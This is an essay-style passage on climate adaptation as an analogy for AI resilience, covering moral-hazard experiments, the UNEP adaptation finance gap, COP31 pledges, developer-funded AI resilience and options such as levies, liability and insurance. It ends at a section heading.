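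The reply seems right about what happens after people lose control but less convincing about the period before. Keeping fallbacks and limiting what AI systems may decide could raise the level of capability at which people lose control, and careless dependence could lower it, much as construction in the Maldives weakened the islands before the sea did. Nobody knows how far preparation could raise that level or can measure where it lies, so a government that relied on preparation would be betting that developers stop below it.

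## Experiments on whether preparing for harm weakens support for preventing it

Preparing for a harm would do less good if it also made people less willing to prevent that harm. Economists call this moral hazard. For example, someone with fire insurance has less reason to check the wiring. In climate policy, the worry is that people who expect to cope with warming will press less for emission cuts. Researchers also call this crowding out or mitigation deterrence.

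Cutting back on prevention because adaptation works can be reasonable. A shopkeeper who has bought a good safe, for example, may not need a better lock. It becomes a mistake when people overestimate how well they will cope, or when the harm would fall on others.

Even then, adaptation may be worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would lose £1,000 million from some danger if it did nothing. A law that would halve the loss has a 40% chance of passing, so the expected loss is £800 million. An adaptation programme that removes 30% of the loss leaves the country better off even if it destroys all support for the law, because the loss is then £700 million. But a programme that removes only 10% does more harm than good if it lowers the law's chance of passing below about 22%. If adaptation can't reduce the harm at all, as may be true after people lose control of AI systems,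 any fall in support for prevention makes things worse.

### The taboo on adaptation

*Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007), a commentary in *Nature*, describes how common Al Gore's early hostility to adaptation became among people who wanted emission cuts. It quotes an earlier comparison with the religious right's distaste for sex education. In both cases, opponents expected the policy to encourage the behaviour they wanted to stop.

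Pielke and colleagues gave three reasons for ending the taboo. Emission cuts would take decades to noticeably affect the climate, vulnerability was rising for reasons unrelated to emissions, and developing countries were asking for help. A preoccupation with prevention can also weaken adaptation. Pielke and colleagues thought the focus on emissions was distracting governments from other causes of harm. Officials in the Philippines, for example, had begun to worry about sea level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more.

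Al Gore told *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention", but that he changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help (Pielke 2008, *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*). That is a good reason to help them, but it doesn't show that his original fear was wrong.

The argument returned in October 2025, when Bill Gates published a memo saying that we should judge climate policy by its effect on human welfare even more than by its effect on emissions or temperature. Gates still wanted cheaper clean technology to cut emissions to zero. Critics replied that this was a false choice, since warming also harms the poor. Donald Trump, who has long called climate change a hoax, welcomed the memo as an admission that Gates had been wrong, which Gates called a misreading. The episode shows how easily an opponent of prevention can use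 an argument for adaptation, but Trump had opposed emission cuts for years before the memo.

### Reading about adaptation

In experiments on adaptation itself, reading or thinking about it has either slightly raised support for cutting emissions or left it unchanged. Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, asked one group about ways to adapt to rising seas in their area and compared them with a group that was not asked. People who had considered adaptation were more willing to reduce their own emissions, whether or not they believed strongly in climate change. This is likely because planning for a flood in your own street makes the danger feel closer.

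The effect may be small, though. *Perceptions of sea-level rise in Wellington City and Kapiti Coast districts* (2012), a Victoria University of Wellington survey, found that information about rising seas increased concern and support for action on almost every question, but usually only slightly.

In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation* (2015), Carrico, Truelove and colleagues showed people a news article about an irrigation technology. One version presented it as a way to use water more efficiently, another as a way to reduce emissions, and a third as protection against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment found that adaptation news reduced support for cutting emissions.

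British researchers ran a broader test in 2014 with 800 people. Each person read about either adapting to climate change or cutting emissions, with examples of action by either individuals or the government. On average, people who read about adaptation supported emission cuts no less than people who read about cutting emissions. Those who had worried little about climate change beforehand were more supportive after reading about adaptation, while those who had worried a lot were more supportive after reading about cutting emissions. These differences were small compared with the effect of people's existing concern.

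Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, had 2,000 Americans read an article about a proposed rise in the gasoline tax. The control group read that failing to slow climate change could bring catastrophe, and the other groups read about the costs of adapting. Mentioning these costs slightly raised support for the tax. The researchers' article in The Conversation, *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs*, reports that the effect was larger when participants read a figure of $500 a year in extra electricity bills. This finding is useful to campaigners but is weak evidence about moral hazard, because learning that adaptation will be expensive gives people little reason to worry less about climate change.

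### Geoengineering as a harder test

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. It is a harder test of whether the prospect of a remedy makes people complacent, because it seems to offer a quick and fairly cheap way to avoid much of the warming without cutting emissions.

Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, described solar geoengineering to half of their American respondents and then asked all of them how they would vote on a national carbon tax costing the average person $10 a month. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, let participants donate real money to a climate charity, using up to 30 pence they had earned by answering questions correctly. They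 included texts on abortion and gene editing to hide the study's purpose. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, showed Facebook advertisements for a large environmental group to about 340,000 people across three experiments.

| Experiment | What people did | Comparison group | Shown geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry and colleagues | Said they would vote for a carbon tax | 65.5% | 68.7% |
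| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Donated to a climate charity | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Clicked on a climate petition | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Rated a carbon tax from 1 to 5 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Merk and Wagner (one of several messages) | "Liked" the environmental group's page | 1.68% | 1.51% |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Cherry and colleagues do report a significant 3.5-percentage-point rise in support for the tax after adjusting for people's other answers, but people gave some of those answers after reading about geoengineering. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* that this kind of adjustment can bias a result.

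Antoan and colleagues had 2,509 Americans read about geoengineering, emission cuts, both or neither, and then rate eight climate policies. None of the texts significantly changed average support for the policies. Those who read about geoengineering became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts, which is the opposite of complacency. The text described the risks of geoengineering as well as its benefits, and many readers seem to have taken it as a sign of how serious global warming had become.

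The main exception comes from *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019), which found that some descriptions of geoengineering lowered Americans' support for cutting emissions. Support fell after a highly optimistic description that suggested people wouldn't have to do much more about climate change, but not after a more moderate one. Overselling a remedy can therefore create moral hazard.

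The null results are also less precise than they seem. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could rule out a change of more than five percentage points in the share of people who donated. Only about 15% donated, so a five-point fall would be a loss of a third of the donors. Their experiment is good evidence against a collapse in support, but it could easily have missed the loss of one donor in ten.

### Beyond the questionnaire

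These experiments record what people do a few minutes after reading a short text, so they can't show what happens after people have lived with a protective measure for years, as those behind levees do.

Policy also depends on how policymakers expect the public to react. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), groups of players tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the "citizens", decided how much to contribute to emission cuts. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they withheld geoengineering even though using it would have made everyone better off. The taboo on adaptation may have done similar damage if campaigners neglected useful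 protection because they misjudged how the public would react.

Unlike some real companies and politicians, the players in the policymaker role had nothing to gain from delaying emission cuts. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Wagner and Merk called crowding out "clearly real" and expected vested interests to use geoengineering as another excuse to do too little about emissions. Their Facebook experiments later found little sign of it among the public, but Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine, for *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024), that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want".

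Oil companies have made the argument he fears. In 2012 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of ExxonMobil, told the Council on Foreign Relations that people would adapt to a changing climate, which he called an engineering problem with engineering solutions. Governments can also pay for adaptation while resisting prevention. Florida has spent heavily on flood protection since 2021, and in 2024 its governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law that removed most references to climate change from state statutes and banned wind turbines in the state's coastal waters.

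It is much harder to show that adaptation caused the resistance. ExxonMobil had a financial reason to oppose strict emission limits regardless of adaptation. Florida's politicians could have opposed emission cuts just as firmly without a flood programme, since their policy matches their voters' preferences. *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* reports experiments in which Republicans favoured adaptation over emission cuts and Democrats favoured the reverse. Some governments that adapt without cutting emissions might otherwise do nothing.

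European cities show the opposite pattern from Florida. *How are cities planning to respond to climate change?* (Reckien, Salvia and colleagues, 2018) examined 885 of them and found that about 66% had a plan to cut emissions, 26% had a plan to adapt, and about 33% had neither. Almost every city with an adaptation plan must therefore have had an emissions plan as well, which is evidence against the idea that cities usually choose one instead of the other. But rich cities with environmentally minded voters are likely to write both kinds of plan, and a plan may not lead to any cuts. A better study would follow similar cities over time and check whether those that built defences then cut their emissions more slowly.

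### Messages about AI risk

In debates about AI, some critics feared that talk of human extinction would draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

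Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that people can worry about two dangers at once. But moral hazard comes from reassurance. Someone who reads that banks and hospitals are ready for AI-enabled attacks could stay just as worried about AI but see less need for a law that limits access to models. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about the harms, so their results can't show whether messages about resilience would weaken support for regulation.

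Researchers could easily test this directly. One group would read an article about AI-enabled attacks and the defences that hospitals, banks and water companies are building. A second would read about the same attacks with no mention of defences, and a third would read that the defences will soon have the problem under control. The researchers would then ask everyone whether the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model. Judging by the geoengineering experiments, the first article would probably have little effect on support, and the third, which is overconfident, might lower it. The effects could be larger for AI, because many people have had less time to form a view on AI laws than on carbon taxes. The same test would be worth running on legislators and their staff.

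### When AI developers pay for resilience

AI developers have a stronger motive than most funders to prefer resilience to prevention. A rule that keeps a model off the market reduces its developer's sales, while funding a stockpile of masks costs the developer only the grant. Defensive software may even bring in customers. A developer could also cite society's preparations as a reason to let it release a more dangerous model.

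The OpenAI Foundation has pledged large sums to resilience. Most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give away when the company does well. It also appoints the company's board, so it can restrain OpenAI in ways an ordinary charity could not. Researchers who depend on such a funder might hesitate to conclude that a company should not build a particular system, though this is conjecture.

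In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on making AI systems do what people intend. He now considers that work critical but only "one part of the puzzle", because society also needs independent research, public infrastructure and coordination across the industry. The foundation's programme therefore covers AI's effects on young people and defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, but also the safety of AI models, including independent institutions to evaluate them. He also wants much of the money for cybersecurity to go to important organisations that can't afford to protect themselves.

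This is a reasonable reply to the claim that resilience is only a distraction, since a funder that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to pay for independent testing. But Zaremba proposes no limits on which capabilities companies may build or release, and his example of electricity suggests that such limits matter. He credits much of electricity's safety to insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing laboratories and electrical codes, and several of these constrained the people who made and installed the equipment.

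Developers' positions on regulation are better evidence of their intentions than their grants are. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI laws. That year Anthropic, which also pays for research on adapting to AI, endorsed a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. So a company that pays for resilience may support or resist prevention.

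A government could reduce the conflict of interest by collecting the money as a levy and having an independent body decide how to spend it. It could also make preparation a condition of release. For example, it could bar a company from widely releasing a model that finds software flaws until 95 of the country's 100 water plants had repaired the flaws the model found. The company would then have a reason to help struggling plants, but also a reason to exaggerate how ready they were, so someone else would have to check.

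## Accounts of what adaptation costs and who pays

A government that wanted AI developers to pay a levy for resilience would have to estimate what resilience costs in order to set the rate. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) makes such an estimate for climate change in its Adaptation Gap Reports, which compare the money developing countries need to adapt with the money rich countries provide. The difference is called the adaptation finance gap.

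The latest edition came out on 4 November 2026. UNEP expects developing countries to need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, according to *'The world is not ready'* (2026), a UN news story carried by Global Issues. In 2024 they received $28.2 billion to $31.7 billion in international public money for adaptation, roughly a tenth of that amount.

### How UNEP estimates the need

UNEP estimates the need in two ways, both described in its 2023 *Finance Gap Update*. One uses computer models of each sector. For coasts, the model takes a forecast of sea level and finds the amount of protection that minimises the combined cost of defences and remaining flood damage. Other models cover sectors such as rivers, roads and power supplies. In 2023 the estimates for all sectors added up to $215 billion a year for the current decade, with a range of $130 billion to $415 billion.

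The other method starts from what countries say they need in their national climate plans. In 2023, 85 plans included a figure. UNEP's researchers divided each figure by the country's population, found the median for each income group, and multiplied it by the population of all developing countries in that group. Suppose three poor countries ask for $20, $40 and $150 per person a year. The median is $40, so if 500 million people live in poor countries, the estimate for the group is $20 billion a year. The actual estimate for all groups was $387 billion a year, with a range of $101 billion to $975 billion. Using the median limits the effect of one extravagant plan, but every country hoping for foreign money has a reason to ask for a lot, and the median can't correct for that.

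UNEP's *Developing countries will need US$310 billion annually for climate change adaptation* (2025) reports that the two methods gave $310 billion and $365 billion in 2025. With ranges as wide as those of 2023, the two estimates could easily be this close by chance.

Mizuno (2024), in *Beyond the adaptation finance gap*, a paper for a Japanese research institute, critically examines UNEP's 2023 estimate. His best example is river flooding, where the modellers tried three goals for a country, which were to keep its present standard of protection, keep flood damage constant as a share of its economy, or keep the damage constant in money. The choice of goal changed the cost by a factor of up to five, more than the choice of emissions scenario did. UNEP used the middle figure without explaining why. The original flood study also looked for the most economically worthwhile level of protection,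 which cost about half as much as the goal UNEP chose.

He also objects that the estimate mixes climate change with ordinary bad weather. Rich countries' obligations under the UN climate convention cover only change that people caused, but a flood wall also protects against floods that would have happened anyway. Some of the infrastructure studies included earthquakes too. The distinction matters for working out how much rich countries owe, but much less for a town that needs the wall either way.

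The size of the gap also depends on whose money is counted. In 2023 UNEP said needs were 10 to 18 times the available finance. Mizuno points out that two other organisations reanalysed the same work and put the need at about $212 billion. By Mizuno's account, they counted $56 billion of finance towards it and concluded that funding had to rise almost fourfold. The Adaptation Committee of the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, says there is "no definitive cost of adaptation". UNEP's figures are good evidence that the shortfall is large, but they can't show whether a particular country needs £1 billion or £3 billion.

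### Why tripling would cover less than a third

The range for 2024 comes from different ways of counting. According to Down To Earth, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks these payments, put adaptation finance at $34.7 billion that year. About $3 billion of this was private investment that public money had attracted. Without it, the total is $31.7 billion, the top of UNEP's range.

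Tripling the 2024 flow of $28.2 billion would give about $85 billion a year, or 28% of the $305 billion needed. Tripling the $40 billion that countries had aimed to reach by 2025 would give $120 billion, or 39%. UNEP's published figures are 20% and 29%, because it allows for inflation. Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) puts needs in 2035 at $420 billion, which is probably the same $305 billion in 2035 prices. Dividing the two tripled sums by $420 billion gives UNEP's percentages.

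Even the $305 billion leaves out what private companies need for their own adaptation. Including that could double it.

### Three promises

In 2021, the UN's annual climate conference (COP) in Glasgow urged rich countries to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025. By the OECD's figures, adaptation finance was $18.8 billion in 2019, so the target is about $37.6 billion, which is $5.8 billion more than the 2024 total. In *Adaptation Gap Report 2025*, Neufeldt, Hammill and colleagues (2025) expected rich countries to miss the goal on current trends. A year later, UNEP thought they might still meet it, because development banks had probably lent much more. The figures for 2025 aren't out yet.

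At COP30 in Brazil in 2025, countries called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035, but they didn't agree on what to triple. *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* (Hong, 2026) reports that a year later, developing countries argued they couldn't plan around a goal with no baseline, no path towards it and no way to track it. African governments wanted rules on whether to count private money and how to treat loans. Rich countries proposed leaving adaptation finance out of the text.

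COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, was a chance to settle this. The Turkish and Australian hosts proposed an overall political statement, the Antalya Pact, but Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge* reports that a late draft dropped the $120 billion figure. The pact failed on 22 November 2026, two days after the conference was due to end. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours.

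The main dispute was over prevention. The EU refused to accept a text that didn't acknowledge the role of fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for an advocacy group that campaigns for developing countries. They say many poorer countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. Adaptation money was therefore part of a package that failed for other reasons, although the pact would have done little for it anyway.

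Countries did agree on 36 separate items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They moved the Adaptation Fund, a small UN fund for projects in developing countries, fully under the Paris Agreement. They also set up a task force to improve the indicators of progress on adaptation, and agreed rules for two more years of talks on finance. The call to triple adaptation finance still stands, but countries have not agreed on a starting point.

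The Adaptation Fund raised $50.2 million at COP31, a sixth of its annual target, and more than half of that came from Spain. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, puts rich governments' new pledges for all climate purposes at $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. The final fall could be smaller, since Germany, France and Japan hadn't yet announced their plans. But a government planning a twenty-year flood defence can't rely on pledges that may not come.

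### Paying for losses that have already happened

Countries agreed in 2022 to create a separate fund for residual harm, known as the loss and damage fund, and asked for the first proposals in 2025. By COP31, 119 developing countries had sent in 176 requests totaling about $2.8 billion. The fund had set aside $250 million for its start-up phase.

In August 2026, floods devastated part of Nepal while the fund was closed to applications. Its board held its first emergency meeting and provisionally set aside another $21.6 million to test a way of accepting requests outside the application period. Nepal requested $20 million, which Carbon Brief puts at 0.7% of what the floods cost.

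Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, reports that developing countries at Antalya wanted the fund to pay automatically after an extreme event, without a meeting each time. They also wanted the text to call on rich countries to contribute. Rich countries resisted both, and the final text mentions neither. A payment that arrives a year after a flood can still help rebuild a road, but it's too late for a family that has had to sell its animals to buy food.

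### Why prevention gets more of the money

About a quarter of the climate finance that rich countries provided or attracted in 2024 was for adaptation, while nearly two thirds was for cutting emissions. One reason is that the benefits of adaptation are mostly local, so a German taxpayer gains almost nothing from a Kenyan flood wall.

Lack of revenue is a bigger obstacle for private investors. A solar farm can repay a loan by selling electricity. A sea wall may save far more than it costs (Neufeldt and colleagues cite $14 of avoided damage for each $1 spent on coastal protection), but the savings go to thousands of households that aren't billed for it. Neufeldt and colleagues estimate that private investors could put about $50 billion a year into countries' public adaptation priorities, compared with about $5 billion now.

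Success is also hard to see, because little happens when a warning system works. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. This gives politicians who want to be re-elected a good reason to wait until after a disaster to spend.

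The comparison with AI holds only in part, because some protection sells well. The research firm Gartner expected organisations to spend about $213 billion on information security in 2025, mostly to protect themselves. But there is little profit in securing a water company that can't pay, or in storing masks for a pandemic that may never come. These are the nearest equivalents of the sea wall, and markets may neglect them even while supplying products such as spam filters well.

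### Labels, loans and the poorest countries

Donors decide for themselves which projects count as adaptation. In 2021 the aid charity CARE checked 112 projects in six countries and concluded that donors had overstated the adaptation money in them by 42%. The projects included a bridge in Vietnam and houses in Nepal to replace those lost in an earthquake. CARE campaigns for more adaptation finance and didn't choose the projects at random, so the figure may not hold worldwide. But Romain Weikmans and colleagues also found donors' adaptation labels unreliable when they read the descriptions of more than 5,000 projects from 2012.

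Even correctly labelled adaptation finance may not be new money. Oxfam and CARE (2025) complain that governments are diverting aid from other development work to meet their climate goals. If a donor moves £10 million from a vaccination programme to a flood programme, adaptation finance rises by £10 million, but the recipient country could end up more vulnerable.

Loans made up 73% of public climate finance in 2023 and 67% in 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). The usual totals count a loan at its full value. Suppose a country borrows $100 million at a low rate and saves $30 million compared with a bank loan. The accounts show $100 million of support, but the gift is worth $30 million, and the country has to repay the rest. A solar farm can earn the money to repay its loan, but repayments for a sea wall come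 out of the same budget as schools and hospitals.

Low-income countries received only 7% of all climate finance in 2024, or about $9.6 billion. They get better terms, since grants made up around 65% of their public climate finance from 2016 to 2024, according to the Jamaica Stock Exchange. Income is only a rough guide to vulnerability, because some small islands are fairly rich and very exposed. Even so, 7% seems too small a share to match low-income countries' need.

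Promised money may also take years to reach anyone. UNEP's 2023 report found that donors had paid out only 66% of the adaptation money they had committed in recent years, compared with 98% for development finance overall, partly because weak institutions struggle to spend it.

### The nearest thing to an AI account

Nobody publishes an equivalent account for AI, but some of the figures it would include are public. It helps to distinguish money that a funder has pledged (said it will spend) from money it has committed (set aside for a purpose or recipient) and money it has paid.

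| Source and purpose | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation: curing diseases, and technical work on AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledged in October 2025 without a deadline |
| OpenAI: cyberdefence | $1 billion | Committed |
| OpenAI Foundation: community groups, including AI literacy | $50 million | Committed; it awarded $40.5 million in December 2025 |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations: democracy, work, education and security | $500 million over five years | Pledged in October 2025 |
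| Anthropic: finding and repairing software flaws | Up to $100 million in free use of its models, and $4 million in donations | Committed in April 2026 |
| Anthropic: AI's economic effects | $10 million | Pledged |
| UK AI Security Institute: making society safer as AI spreads | Up to £4 million | Offered as grants |
| US government: cybersecurity for states and towns | $1 billion over four years from 2022 | Congress provided the money, but not specifically for AI |

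Adding up this table would be a mistake, because the largest entry, the foundation's $25 billion pledge, covers two programmes and the foundation did not say how much would go to each. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, but that figure also combined resilience with medical research and other work. When the foundation made the pledge, its shares in OpenAI were worth about $130 billion, roughly five times the amount pledged. The pledge would be hard to keep if those shares lost most of their value.

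Free use of a model raises the same problem as a loan. Anthropic can count $100 million of credits at the price customers pay, although they cost it less to provide. A hospital that needs an engineer can't pay one in credits, which are much more useful to a software company that already has engineers and wants to search its code for flaws.

It is unclear which public spending should count as spending on AI resilience. A town that uses a federal grant to replace old computers is safer from AI-enabled attacks, whether or not anyone had AI in mind. Governments already spend billions on AI resilience if such spending counts, but very little if only programmes with AI in the title do. Under the narrower definition, an official could raise the total just by renaming a grant. Mizuno's complaint about floods that would have happened anyway applies almost unchanged to this spending.

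The identifiable recipients are mostly in rich countries. OpenAI's community grants went to 208 American non-profits. The first partners in Anthropic's software programme included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, but also the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that people use everywhere. A clinic in Malawi can install the resulting repairs, but it would need other money for training and backups, and no programme in the table exists mainly to fund those.

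Spending on AI itself is far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI, and planned to spend much more in 2026. As an illustration, if the OpenAI Foundation gave half its pledge to resilience over ten years, it would spend $1.25 billion a year, or about 0.3% of what the four companies spent in 2025.

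This comparison shows where the money is, but not how much resilience is worth buying. We shouldn't expect spending on stockpiles to match spending on data centres, because only data centres earn revenue. Saying that resilience is underfunded requires an estimate of how much is needed.

### What an estimate of AI adaptation needs would take

UNEP's modellers have sea-level forecasts, maps of who lives near the sea, and decades of experience pricing sea walls. Anyone estimating the cost of adapting to AI has no agreed forecasts of which capabilities will spread when, few measurements of how much a given defence reduces losses, and no collection of costed national plans to extrapolate from.

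Better data wouldn't remove the need to choose a goal. Take an invented country with 200 hospitals, each of which loses an average of £1 million a year to cyberattacks. AI will raise that to £3 million if nobody does anything. The hospitals could buy three levels of protection:

| Goal | Yearly cost per hospital | Remaining loss per hospital | Need for all 200 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total of cost and loss | £0.4 million | £1.4 million | £80 million |
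| Losses no higher than today | £1 million | £1 million | £200 million |
| Half of today's losses | £2.4 million | £0.5 million | £480 million |

All three figures come from the same facts. An economist would probably choose the first, a health minister might promise the second, and a patients' group could reasonably demand the third, since hospitals lose more than money in an attack.

A useful estimate would start with one threat in one sector. Researchers would specify a capability, such as a freely available model's ability to find flaws in common hospital software, and a date by which criminals might have it. They would try several defences in a sample of hospitals and record how much each one costs and how far it reduces successful attacks. They would then subtract what hospitals would have spent anyway, and publish a figure for each goal instead of a single total. They could later do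 the same for water plants or banks, but they would need to update the estimates often because a new model can change the threat within months.

Pandemic preparation shows that such an estimate is possible. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization put the cost of preparing the world for pandemics at about $31 billion a year, and said international funding would have to rise by about $10.5 billion to cover it. Their estimate didn't account for pathogens designed with AI to evade the response, which could cost much more to prepare for.

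Some harms, such as a permanent loss of control to AI systems, may be impossible to recover from regardless of spending. An estimate of adaptation needs that leaves them out will look reassuringly small, so estimates should list the harms they exclude.

### Ways to pay

Global Issues' *COP31* (2026) reports growing pressure at COP31 on rich countries and major polluters to pay their fair share. New York State had already tried to make polluters pay, through a 2024 law that would charge large fossil fuel companies $75 billion over 25 years for adaptation, in proportion to their past emissions. The federal government sued to stop it.

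A levy on AI developers would be easier to collect, because there are few of them and they are rich. A 1% levy on the $400 billion of capital spending would raise $4 billion a year, although some of that spending has little to do with AI. The money could pay for masks or for engineers at water plants, and nobody would have to prove which company caused which harm. But a flat levy doesn't reward companies for being careful, and a developer in another country may escape it. Revenue can also fall suddenly. The Adaptation Fund used to get most of its income from a 2% share of the carbon credits from a UN scheme, and that income fell sharply when the price of credits collapsed after 2011. Revenue from a levy on data centre construction would likewise fall when a boom ended, even though the models already in circulation would be as dangerous as before.

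Liability, by contrast, gives a company a reason to prevent harm by making it pay for the harm it causes. It suits cases with a clear victim and a clear cause, but works badly for catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose releasing a model would earn £2 billion but carries a 1% chance of doing £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £10 billion, so the company shouldn't release the model. But if the company is worth only £100 billion, its expected loss is £1 billion, and the release looks profitable. In climate policy, rich countries have refused even to discuss liability. The decision that adopted the Paris Agreement says that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation.

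Insurance can pay quickly. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the country received about $240 million from a regional insurance pool and a catastrophe bond, which pays out when a storm reaches a set strength. The money covered less than 3% of the estimated damage, but it arrived within weeks, while the loss and damage fund was still collecting its first applications. Insurers can also demand precautions. A cyber insurer may refuse to cover a hospital that has no offline backups, and that refusal is probably a stronger incentive than government advice.

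AI risks are difficult to insure because AI could harm many customers at once. If each of 10,000 hospitals has a separate 1% chance of a serious attack each year, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and set its prices to cover them. If the hospitals all use the same AI system, and criminals have a 1% chance of breaking it each year, the average is still 100 claims a year. But most years have no claims, and about one year in 100 has 10,000, which bankrupts the insurer. Lloyd's of London already requires its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks from ordinary cyber policies. The United States handles a similar problem with nuclear power by making every reactor operator contribute after a serious accident at any reactor, which creates a pool of about $16 billion. AI developers could share a similar pool, which would give them a reason to care about one another's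 safety.

Public money has to cover much of the remaining cost, including damage from attacks that use openly released models when no solvent company is responsible. Taxes spread the cost most widely, and a government can spend the money on people who could never afford insurance. But political support for this spending can fade, as the fall in climate pledges shows. A long-term fund with its own source of income, such as a levy, would depend less on each year's budget than a grant programme would.

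Compensation through courts and insurers comes after the harm, although the prospect of paying it may make companies more careful beforehand. A levy or a tax can fund preparation in advance, such as buying masks before a pandemic starts. Compensation would be no help after a catastrophe that left no courts or insurers to provide it.

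## Country comparisons of the capacity to adapt

Two countries that spend the same amount on adaptation can get very different levels of protection, because a government needs more than money to adapt. Climate researchers call everything it needs, including money, adaptive capacity. *Uncertainty in adaptive capacity* (2005) describes this as the "asset base" from which people can adapt. Adaptive capacity is therefore what a country could do, which may be more than it has done.

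*The Weakest Link Hypothesis for Adaptive Capacity* (Tol and Yohe, 2006) restates eight ingredients of the capacity to adapt that the economists Gary Yohe and Richard Tol listed in 2001. They are technology, resources and how evenly people share them, institutions, education, social ties and property rights, ways to spread risk such as insurance, decision-makers who can tell good information from bad, and a public that understands where the danger comes from. A water company facing AI-enabled attacks needs most of these. Someone has to write a patch, someone has to pay engineers to install it, a regulator may have to require it, and the managers have to believe the warning.

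### Income, institutions and disaster deaths

Researchers usually test such lists by using regression to find which national characteristics go with fewer disaster deaths. The best-known study, by the economist Matthew Kahn (2005), covers more than 4,000 disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. It opens by comparing two countries, in a passage quoted by the Australian news site Crikey. India had 14 major earthquakes in those years, which killed 32,117 people, while the United States had 18, which killed 143.

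Kahn found that richer countries have about as many disasters as poorer ones but far fewer deaths from them. Kahn's model predicts that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

Other researchers put more weight on institutions. *The determinants of vulnerability and adaptive capacity at the national level* (Brooks, Adger and Kelly, 2005) finds 11 indicators strongly related to deaths in climate disasters, and links adaptive capacity mainly to governance, civil and political rights, and literacy. The project report behind that study, *New indicators of vulnerability and adaptive capacity* (Adger, Brooks and colleagues, 2004), concludes that capacity depends more on social infrastructure and accountable institutions than on the level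 of economic activity.

Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, complains that most studies use income as a stand-in for adaptive capacity, so their advice amounts to "grow rich before the next natural disaster hits". He also points out that the usual disaster database records only events that did substantial harm. If a well-run country gets through a storm without substantial harm, the storm isn't recorded, so the data leave out the best examples of adaptation.

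Tol therefore added a second dataset from instruments such as rain gauges and seismographs, which includes extreme events that hurt nobody. In countries that collect more tax, an extreme event was less likely to kill anyone, but the events that did kill people killed a larger share of the population. Tol attributes this to governments protecting people from smaller hazards first, as a levee stops all but the worst floods.

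The link between good government and safety disappeared when each country was compared only with its own past, and only income and the severity of the event still mattered. Governments change so little over a few decades that this method had almost no variation to measure. The regressions are good evidence that well-governed countries are safer, but much weaker evidence that reforming a government makes its country safer.

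### The scarcest ingredient

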